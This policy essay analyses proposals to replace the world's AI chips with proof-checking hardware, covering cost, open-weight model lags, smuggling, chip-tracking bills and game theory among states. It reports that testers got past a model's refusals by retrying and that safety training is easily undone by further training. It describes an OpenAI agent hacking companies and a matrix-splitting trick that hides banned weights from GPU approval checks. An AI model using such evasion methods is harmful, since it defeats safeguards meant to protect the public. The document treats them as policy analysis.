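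A batch of advanced chips spends roughly three to four months in the factory before packaging and testing. If the first samples contain a mistake in the circuit, the designers have to correct it and wait for another batch. A chip with a proof about its design should need fewer of these corrections, but testers would still have to check whether the factory had made what the proof describes.

Destroying the chips would be easy compared with getting them to the destruction sites and making sure that none had been left behind. Destroying 10 million in one year would require handling about 27,000 a day, or 270 a day at each of a hundred sites.

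### What replacement would cost

An H100 cost about $34,000 in 2022, and the performance per dollar of the best AI chips has roughly doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $11,000 by the end of 2026. Replacing 50 million H100-equivalents would then cost about $560 billion for the chips alone, if a proof checker added little to the price. Servers and installation would add a good deal, although many existing buildings and power connections could stay in use.

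This estimate is less than $1 trillion, the smaller of the two sums Tegmark and Omohundro considered. It is also less than AI companies spend in a year or two, since Epoch AI puts annual spending on AI equipment and buildings at close to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out gaming GPUs, ordinary computers, and the cost of proving the software.

Factories may be a tighter limit than money. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies supply most of their high-bandwidth memory, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI expansion and warns that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. With so few suppliers, a replacement programme would have few companies to persuade,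 but the replacement chips would use capacity that other buyers want for expansion.

The growth rate gives a rough estimate of that sacrifice. If the world's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it doubles about every nine months. Once every factory had switched to proof-checking chips, nine months of production would therefore match all the old computing power. If governments scrapped the old chips t years after the switch, the world would have a fraction 1 − 1/2.5ᵗ of the computing power it would have had with them, ignoring ordinary retirement. That is 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three.

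Waiting therefore makes removal much cheaper, as long as growth continues, but it leaves the old chips in use for those years. Governments that feared an imminent catastrophe would want to scrap the chips at once and accept the loss, while governments that mainly feared falling behind would keep postponing removal.

### The 2024 scenario, two years on

In August 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro described how all this might happen quickly, as a potential positive scenario rather than a forecast. In their scenario, groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to write verified software and design verified hardware. People give the adapted model their existing code and get back fast, provably secure replacements. The world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear", and chipmakers use the same AI to design secure chips for every function. Eventually, manufacturers change GPUs so that they run only constrained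 models. They say replacing hardware will be "a much larger project" than replacing software.

Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and that expectation has held up well. In 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Replacing software with proven code has gone more slowly. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, but it did not lead to a worldwide replacement of code. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries, produced in October 2026 by a model whose weights are private, mainly rule out crashes. The OpenAI agent that hacked several companies in 2026 evidently still found vulnerabilities to exploit.

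The hardware part of the scenario is still limited to specifications and early prototypes, so two years of rapid progress in automated proof have not visibly shortened the wait for new chips. This fits the essay's warning about the size of the job.

### Would AI speed up chip design?

Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that AI will design provably correct chips just as it writes verified software. It is reasonable to expect some of this, because circuits have precise specifications more often than chatbots do, chip companies already use formal verification, and AI can now produce millions of lines of proof in days.

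But design is only part of the schedule. Suppose a new chip takes six years from the first design work to widespread use, including two for design and verification. AI that did this work ten times faster would cut the total to 4.2 years, and even instantaneous design would leave four. To shorten those four years, AI would have to speed up building factories, producing memory and making lithography machines, all of which depend on physical equipment and skilled workers. Robots may eventually help, but making them would also require factories.

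Writing precise specifications could also delay replacement. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, Omohundro suggested starting with pressing problems such as hacking, voting and banking, and leaving deeper philosophical questions for later. A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography replied that formally defining much simpler concepts had taken decades, and questioned Omohundro's optimism. Even if starting with a few problems got the first rules written quickly, chips that enforced only those rules would have to be updated or replaced again before they could prevent other catastrophes.

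AI would also help companies design chips that don't check proofs. If it halves the time needed to design a proof-checking GPU, it may also halve the time needed to design a faster GPU without the check, which companies have a stronger commercial reason to build.

### Would a disaster create the demand?

Goldhaber and Omohundro also argue that society usually acts only after harm occurs. They expect that an AI attack on a power grid, financial system or communication network would create huge demand for secure infrastructure, and they want plans and small demonstration networks ready for that moment. They cite a prediction market, where people bet on future events, that gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

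Whether the OpenAI incident counts as a disaster depends on the definition. Afterwards, politicians and campaigners talked mainly about safety standards and bans on superintelligence, and there was no obvious rush to replace processors. A much worse event might change that. The best argument for hoping that a disaster would speed up replacement is that governments can pass emergency laws in weeks, which could shorten the first stage of the timeline. In the slow estimate, that stage takes eight of the 21 years.

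However, they cannot buy chips that nobody has designed, so in an emergency they would use whatever was available, such as guards, inspections, firmware updates or turning data centres off. This is why Goldhaber and Omohundro's advice to prepare in advance is more useful than the hope itself. A disaster could also make replacement harder. Omohundro suggested in the discussion that if upheaval led to war, data centres and chip factories would be likely targets. He thought this might slow AI down, but it would also destroy the factories needed to make the new chips. And people who think the first major failure could be fatal cannot count on demand that arises afterwards.

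### Seven years of AI progress

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

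At this rate, the horizon would double 3.3 times in twelve months, rising tenfold from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Over the 3.7 years in Petrie and Aarne's fastest case, it would double twelve times and reach about 70 working years. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, since shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress. Success on half of a set of software tasks also does not show that a system could cause a catastrophe.

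But the fastest replacement programme would take more than six years, and one more year of the trend would be enough to produce systems far more capable than today's. Those systems would run on the old chips and improve algorithms, so a dangerous system would need fewer old chips while governments were still collecting them.

A government that expected dangerous AI before the mid-2030s would therefore need another way to hold it back until the new processors arrived. It could limit training at monitored sites, or stop factories from making more of the old chips while the replacements were being designed. The second option would do more to limit the number of chips that eventually had to be replaced, but AI companies would have no new chips to buy for several years.

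## AI models anyone can download, and the small machines that run them

While governments wait for new processors, developers will keep publishing powerful AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that hardware rules would stop people from misusing open models. This is true only if nobody can get an unrestricted machine that can run them. How hard that is to ensure depends on how good the published models are and how little equipment they need.

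### Why nobody can undo a release

In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro pointed out that any group in the world can release a model's weights over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. There is therefore no central copy that a court could order deleted.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo this training.

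A little more training is enough, just as it could turn Model A into Model B in the earlier example. A real model has billions of weights, but the owner does not need to know which ones to change. An ordinary training program can adjust them, using examples of dangerous requests paired with helpful answers, until the model answers such requests helpfully too. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusals without retraining it, by trying again a few times.

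A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. This should be harder to reverse than a refusal, because a user would have to teach the model something it never learned well. But it protects people only if every other developer of capable open models does the same. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

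### Which open models lead, and how far they trail

The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is probably Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that its weights were published at the start of November. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on an index that combines nine tests. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best models whose weights were already public, scored 32. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading closed model, scored 58, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November. Western companies publish weights too. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

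A few days before that October result, Kimi had looked much closer to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the same index. Only the tests had changed, and 60% of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Some developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, so the larger gap is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

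Kimi's abilities are also uneven. In the October tests, it scored 67% on general work in a computer terminal, higher than every closed model. On scientific research tasks in a terminal, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Analysts measure an open model's lag in months as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an older version of the index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60. A short lag therefore shows that an open equivalent of a closed model arrives quickly, but the best closed model may still be much more capable when it does.

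Estimates of the lag depend on who measures it and on what:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.
- CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- AISI measured 4 to 7 months for hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
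- In October 2026 Epoch AI measured 6 to 7 months for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

One of AISI's tests was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so the test is a better measure of the models' relative skill than of their chances against a well-run company.

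### What equipment a leading model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists its number format as MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. That averages 4.25 bits per weight. If the whole model uses this format, it needs

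2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 1,490 gigabytes, plus working memory for the text it is processing. The same calculation for smaller models gives much lower figures:

| Model size | Memory for the weights | Equipment that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi K3) | 1,490 GB | 19 H100s, or one server with eight Nvidia B300s |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 395 GB | Six H100s, or a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
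| 32 billion | 17 GB | One high-end gaming GPU |

Kimi is slightly too big for the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Rounding the weights to 3 bits would shrink it to 1,050 gigabytes, small enough to fit, with some loss of quality.

Kimi can also run without any AI accelerator. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its weights to produce each word fragment, so a computer has to read about 55 gigabytes from memory per fragment. An ordinary server with two terabytes of memory might read 400 gigabytes a second, an assumed but realistic figure, and so produce at most about seven fragments a second. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for long tasks. GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 fragments per task in the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open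 weights model* (2026). At seven fragments a second, a task of that length would take over an hour and a half. A rule that covered only accelerators would not apply to this server.

Small models have stayed fairly close behind the best ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on an early version of the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024, and a model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG scored 51 the following July. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old and predates the long agent tasks that now separate the best models from the rest.

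Even if the true delay is two years, that is much shorter than the seven years a replacement programme would take in the fast case. Models as capable as today's best would be running on gaming GPUs long before the programme finished.

### Why less computing keeps being enough

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year, while Scher and colleagues used a slower rate for the draft treaty, a fall to a third. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOPs to train today would take 10²² in about 2.6 years at Epoch AI's rate, or 4.2 years at the slower one. That reduction would move it from the treaty's prohibited range to the range that needs no approval.

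Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that drop comes from competition and cheaper hardware, so the amount of computing needed falls more slowly than the price.

Neither rate means that the best AI will need less computing. Developers also improve models by letting them work longer on each problem. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Someone with one small machine may therefore have to choose between a weaker answer and a very slow one.

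Another way to shrink a model is distillation. A developer sends a large model many questions, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains a small model to reproduce them. This gives the small model worked solutions that would have been expensive to discover from scratch. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a cheap graphics card. According to Epoch AI's data, it scored 61% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while Anthropic's best model in October 2024 scored 60%. Similar scores on one test don't show that the two models are equally capable in general.

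Keeping weights secret does not prevent distillation, because a paying customer can collect a closed model's answers and train another model on them. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged the model "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. A company can ban customers who collect answers on a large scale, but a processor would have difficulty distinguishing distillation from other training on text.

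Developers can also spread training across many sites. The chips in a data centre normally have to exchange data constantly during training, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and combine the results.

The largest known example may be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers reported in March 2026 that they had trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion word fragments, with participants who could join without approval, and called it the largest run of its kind. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The run therefore used about

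6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs.

That is about a twelfth of the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, and about a thousandth of its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. If the computation needed to train an equally good model keeps falling to a sixth of the previous year's level, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match Kimi K2.5 in about 17 months, provided its organisers had equally good data and methods.

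Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the computing used to train models over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. That seems unlikely, because the early runs were tiny and later ones need many more people to contribute expensive chips.

### Could a single GPU be enough?

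In a 2023 essay on the hardware requirements of AGI, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of that year could run human-level AGI at human speed. He assumed that somebody had already discovered how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

Byrnes starts his argument from the human brain, which shows that a system using about 20 watts can reach human-level intelligence. A computer would only have to run the learning algorithm that the neurons carry out, which might take far fewer operations than imitating every neuron. Byrnes expects this algorithm to differ from today's language models, so he treats their size as weak evidence of how much hardware it would need.

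For comparison, Joseph Carlsmith made an independent estimate in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. An H100 performs about twice that many low-precision operations a second, and the best gaming GPUs come close. A person's first 30 years last about 10⁹ seconds, so learning as fast as a person over that time would take around 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s working at half their peak speed could do that in under two weeks.

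The weakest point is the software. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's algorithm, and nobody knows how long researchers will take to find it. They might also find a version that needs much more computing than the brain. Carlsmith's estimate spanned many powers of ten, and he emphasised that the right software might be very hard to create.

Memory may be as much of an obstacle as speed. The brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one stored one byte of useful information, a copy would take up 100,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 3,000 gaming GPUs with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes's supporters can answer that people seem to remember far less and that much of the brain's wiring may be redundant, but nobody has measured how much of that wiring a human-level mind needs.

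The record of language models supports both sides. The computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen quickly, as Byrnes's view would suggest. But the leading models have kept growing. Kimi K3 needs almost 50 times the memory of the best gaming GPU, and its developers evidently could not get the same performance from a model that fits on one such GPU.

Byrnes's 75% seems too high for a claim about an algorithm nobody has found. But it would be reckless to base a guarantee on his being wrong. If he is right, a single gaming GPU counts as dangerous compute, and replacement would have to cover some 200 million chips, in homes as well as data centres.

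### Whether scale, defenders and guards are enough

Running 100,000 AI agents at once, whether to conduct research or to take over a large part of the economy, would require far more hardware than anyone keeps at home. Controls on large computing sites could therefore limit what people do with open models, even if they cannot stop individuals from running single copies. This is a good reply to the fear that AIs could take over by sheer numbers, although an AI that can hack may be able to steal computing time on other people's machines.

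It is less reassuring about harms that need little computing. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack using 100 million fragments cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model could ever guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, a few weeks of conversation on one machine might be enough.

Defenders can use the stronger closed models. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models, so defenders had a lead then.

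Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

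Papadatos's argument is the stronger one when applied to organisations that repair their systems slowly. The Firefox experiment shows how a defender can even help an attacker, since the attacks came from fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered. A six-month lead is much more useful to a browser company that can update its users within days than to a water company that replaces its control equipment every twenty years.

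This strengthens the case for guarding targets, because a proof about a dam's gates still holds when a better model appears on BitTorrent. But guards cannot stop threats such as persuasion and expert advice, so the spread of weights remains a serious problem there.

### GPUs that refuse unapproved models

Some people would like GPUs to stop dangerous open models without waiting for proofs about the models' behaviour. A 2026 proposal on an online forum suggests that GPUs should refuse to load any model that lacks a safety certificate. The proposal compares this to HTTPS, which lets a browser check a website's certificate before making an encrypted connection. Nvidia would build the check into CUDA, the software most AI programs use to control its GPUs. Since new GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, the check would spread as people bought new hardware.

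According to the proposal itself, nobody knows how to decide conclusively whether a model is safe. The certificate could instead show that the weights are exactly those the developer released, which would block copies retrained to remove refusals. The rule might apply only to models above some level of capability, to spare researchers and hobbyists.

The comparison with HTTPS fails because a GPU's check would work against the GPU's owner. People who browse the web want a warning about unsafe sites, and site owners want visitors, so both have reason to cooperate with HTTPS. A GPU's owner controls the machine and can avoid the check by keeping an old version of CUDA, buying a chip from another manufacturer, or using an ordinary server with plenty of memory. Nvidia's attempt to stop its gaming cards from mining cryptocurrency failed under similar conditions.

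Owners could also disguise a model. Suppose a program needs to multiply a matrix of weights W by an input x. It can fill a matrix A with random numbers, set B = W − A, and use the fact that

Ax + Bx = Wx.

If one of the weights is 1, for example, A might contain 7 in that position and B would contain −6. Neither matrix matches a file on any list of banned models, but adding their outputs gives the original result, apart from small rounding errors. The trick roughly doubles the memory and arithmetic. To block it, the GPU would have to refuse every unapproved large matrix, including those in ordinary scientific work.

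Approval would be more useful at cloud companies, which own the machines and have no reason to evade their own checks. Most people cannot afford a server that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro at full speed, so they have to rent one. A cloud company could check the weights its customers load and refuse copies altered to help with attacks, though it would still need to look for disguised models. This would make the largest open models harder to misuse while they still need rented hardware. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, a model of similar ability could fit on a gaming GPU within about a year.

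## States that refuse or cheat

Cloud companies will keep refusing to run dangerous models only as long as their governments want them to. Chip registers, buy-backs and inspections also depend on governments. If one state with enough chips refuses to enforce the rule, people there can run unproven code, and the resulting AI can do harm anywhere.

### Why the least compliant state sets everyone's protection

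Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the participant who does least determines the result for everybody. Their usual example is smallpox, which the world could eradicate only by eliminating it in every country. An article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, contrasts this with deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everyone, and with climate change, where the result depends on countries' combined effort.

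*Global Disease Eradication*, by the economist Scott Barrett, models the problem. In a population without immunity, one infected person infects R₀ others. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case infects (1 − p)R₀ others, and the disease dies out when that number falls below 1. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so a country has to immunise more than 1 − 1/6, or 83%, of its people. A high world average is not enough, because if most countries reached 95% and one stopped at 60%, each case there would infect 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 others, and travellers would carry the disease abroad.

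A state could undermine a rule requiring proof-checking hardware only if it has, or could make, enough chips for one dangerous system. A state without data centres or chip factories could ignore the rule without creating a danger until somebody moved chips there. As algorithms improve and a dangerous system needs fewer chips, more states could undermine the rule.

Barrett found that the countries in his model can settle into either of two stable outcomes: they all control the disease without eliminating it, or they all eliminate it. Even when every country would be better off if they all eliminated it, the last infected country may not do so, because it considers only its own benefit and its neighbours' vaccinations have already made it safer. Some diseases therefore need international enforcement as well as an agreed goal.

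Smallpox eradication nearly failed, although almost everything favoured it. Barrett first estimated its benefits at about 90 times its costs, then raised the figure to more than 400 times in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007). Yet the World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by only two votes, and for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The last naturally spreading case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

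Replacing the world's computers would be harder than eradicating smallpox. A state might gain a great deal by keeping unrestricted AI while its rivals gave it up, whereas no country gained power by keeping smallpox. Countries could also stop paying for vaccination once smallpox was gone, but governments would have to enforce the hardware rule indefinitely because chips can always be manufactured again.

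### When joining, refusing or cheating pays

Suppose states A and B both have enough chips for dangerous AI. A state that joins the agreement loses 3 points from buying new hardware and giving up some uses of its computers. If only one state has unrestricted computers, it gains 5 points of military and commercial advantage and the other loses 5. If either state keeps unrestricted computers, both lose d points, the expected damage from a catastrophe. Suppose also that A withdraws if B openly refuses to join, and that a cheater buys the new hardware but secretly keeps some old machines.

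| What happens | B's payoff if d = 10 | B's payoff if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both join and comply | −3 | −3 |
| B refuses openly, so A refuses too | −10 | −2 |
| B joins and cheats while A complies | −8 | 0 |
| B joins and complies while A does not | −18 | −10 |

A government that thinks the danger from AI is large (d = 10) does best when both states comply, but one that thinks the danger is small (d = 2) does best by cheating and would rather refuse openly than comply. Neither government wants to comply if the other state doesn't.

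Inspections can change this. If a cheater has a probability q of being caught and losing F points, cheating beats compliance only when the advantage is greater than d + qF. To deter the less fearful government with a penalty of 20 points, inspectors would need at least a 15% chance of catching it. Inspections also reassure the more fearful government. If it thinks A will cheat with probability x, joining is worth −3 − 15x points on average and refusing is worth −10, so it should join if x is below 47%.

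The points are invented, but governments do disagree about the quantities they represent. President Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI is going to win," when asked about controls on AI in July 2026, according to Democracy Now! A government that thinks this way might put the advantage at 15 points instead of 5. It would gain by cheating even if it put the damage at 10, unless the expected penalty was more than 5.

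### What a few suppliers could withhold

The strongest peaceful way to put pressure on a state that refuses is to restrict its supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They think governments could manage the second task with today's technology, because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and no other company can match the scale of its advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Governments could also cut off the memory, which comes from three suppliers, or the lithography machines, which come from one.

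Suppliers' governments could therefore sell advanced chips only to states that accept a proof checker. As a last resort, they could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complicated. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out gaming GPUs and ordinary processors.

The suppliers' governments would all have to maintain the supply embargo while their companies lost money. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A government that wanted those sales could leave the embargo, so the embargo could also fail because of a single country.

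An embargo also does little about chips already delivered. Lithography machines need regular servicing, so withholding it would gradually reduce what a refusing state's existing factories could make, but its finished chips would keep working.

### What China could do without those suppliers

China is the most important case because it has both leading AI companies and its own chip industry. Its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

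Huawei's plans suggest that the gap in quality will last for some years. In September 2025 the company announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, with a planned speed of 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, about half that of an H100. It planned to match the H100 with another chip in late 2027, five years after Nvidia's chip reached the market. The number of chips Huawei can make is more uncertain. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some analysts expected several times as many.

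Even at the low figure of 200,000 chips, one year's production would be enough for ten systems of 10,000 H100-equivalents if each chip were half as fast as an H100. An embargo could therefore leave China well behind in total computing power without keeping it below the threshold for a dangerous system.

Smuggled chips add considerably to that total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI reached it in two ways:

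- It added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
- It multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by their estimated sales, then added chips that buyers had obtained without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, and the share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Many of the allegations remain unproven in court. In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

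Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that chip smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips out of 20 million, universal replacement would have to leave less than 0.05% of chips outside its controls. American export controls have never aimed at that standard, but the comparison shows how much tighter the new controls would have to be.

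A Chinese government that joined an agreement and meant to comply would also have trouble finding the chips, because it might not know who owns them now. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, and in 2024 reporters found dozens of dealers, many with small quantities.

### How governments treat each other's chips and models

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks that exported AI chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions. China then restricted imports of the H20, even though the United States had just allowed sales again. A government this suspicious of a weaker chip it had been buying would be unlikely to let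 a sealed American checker control which programs its computers may run.

One way to track a chip is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay t. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed c is about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip must be within ct/2 of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer. Smugglers can keep the chip offline, but the authorities would notice that it was not replying.

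In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster it could implement them. This is one side's account, since Foster sponsors the bill and had nothing in writing. It suggests that public claims of infeasibility partly reflect commercial interests, though a location check is far simpler than a proof checker.

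The bill would not necessarily require the tracking method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead and give it up to a year to act. Rehman objects that if inspections were predictable, owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived. That version also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. With a universal checker, the United States would have to accept on its own computers the kind of control it has so far proposed only for chips abroad.

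Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could generally rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The rule shows that a government can make refusal harder even for users who never own a chip. It also gives China another reason to avoid depending on equipment that Washington can switch off.

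Some American lawmakers distrust Chinese technology in turn. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Anyone can download and test these models, but that did not satisfy the chairs. A Chinese-designed proof checker would probably meet similar opposition in Washington.

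In early December, Congress was preparing to put three chip bills into its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the measures for the first time. Faisal describes his approval as the last one the bills needed for inclusion:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
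- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and require American permission to service restricted machines in China.

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records a hearing that day on protecting America's advantage in AI, where senators of both parties pressed Huang about smuggling. Nvidia had announced days earlier that some foreign cloud companies must adopt its tracking software.

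These bills are meant to keep advanced chips away from China, which conflicts with using exports to spread a common checker. A Chinese company that buys an American chip with a checker in it comes partly under the system, but one that cannot buy such a chip will use a Chinese one, whose design American suppliers do not control.

### A checker that rivals could accept

A proof checker is easier for rivals to share than most security equipment, because it is small and its answers do not depend on who runs it. The United States and China could each independently write a checker for the same proof language, and every chip could require both to accept a program, so a false proof would have to get past both. If the checkers disagreed, engineers from any country could find the mistake by following the proof line by line, a method that cannot settle disputes about a neural network's weights.

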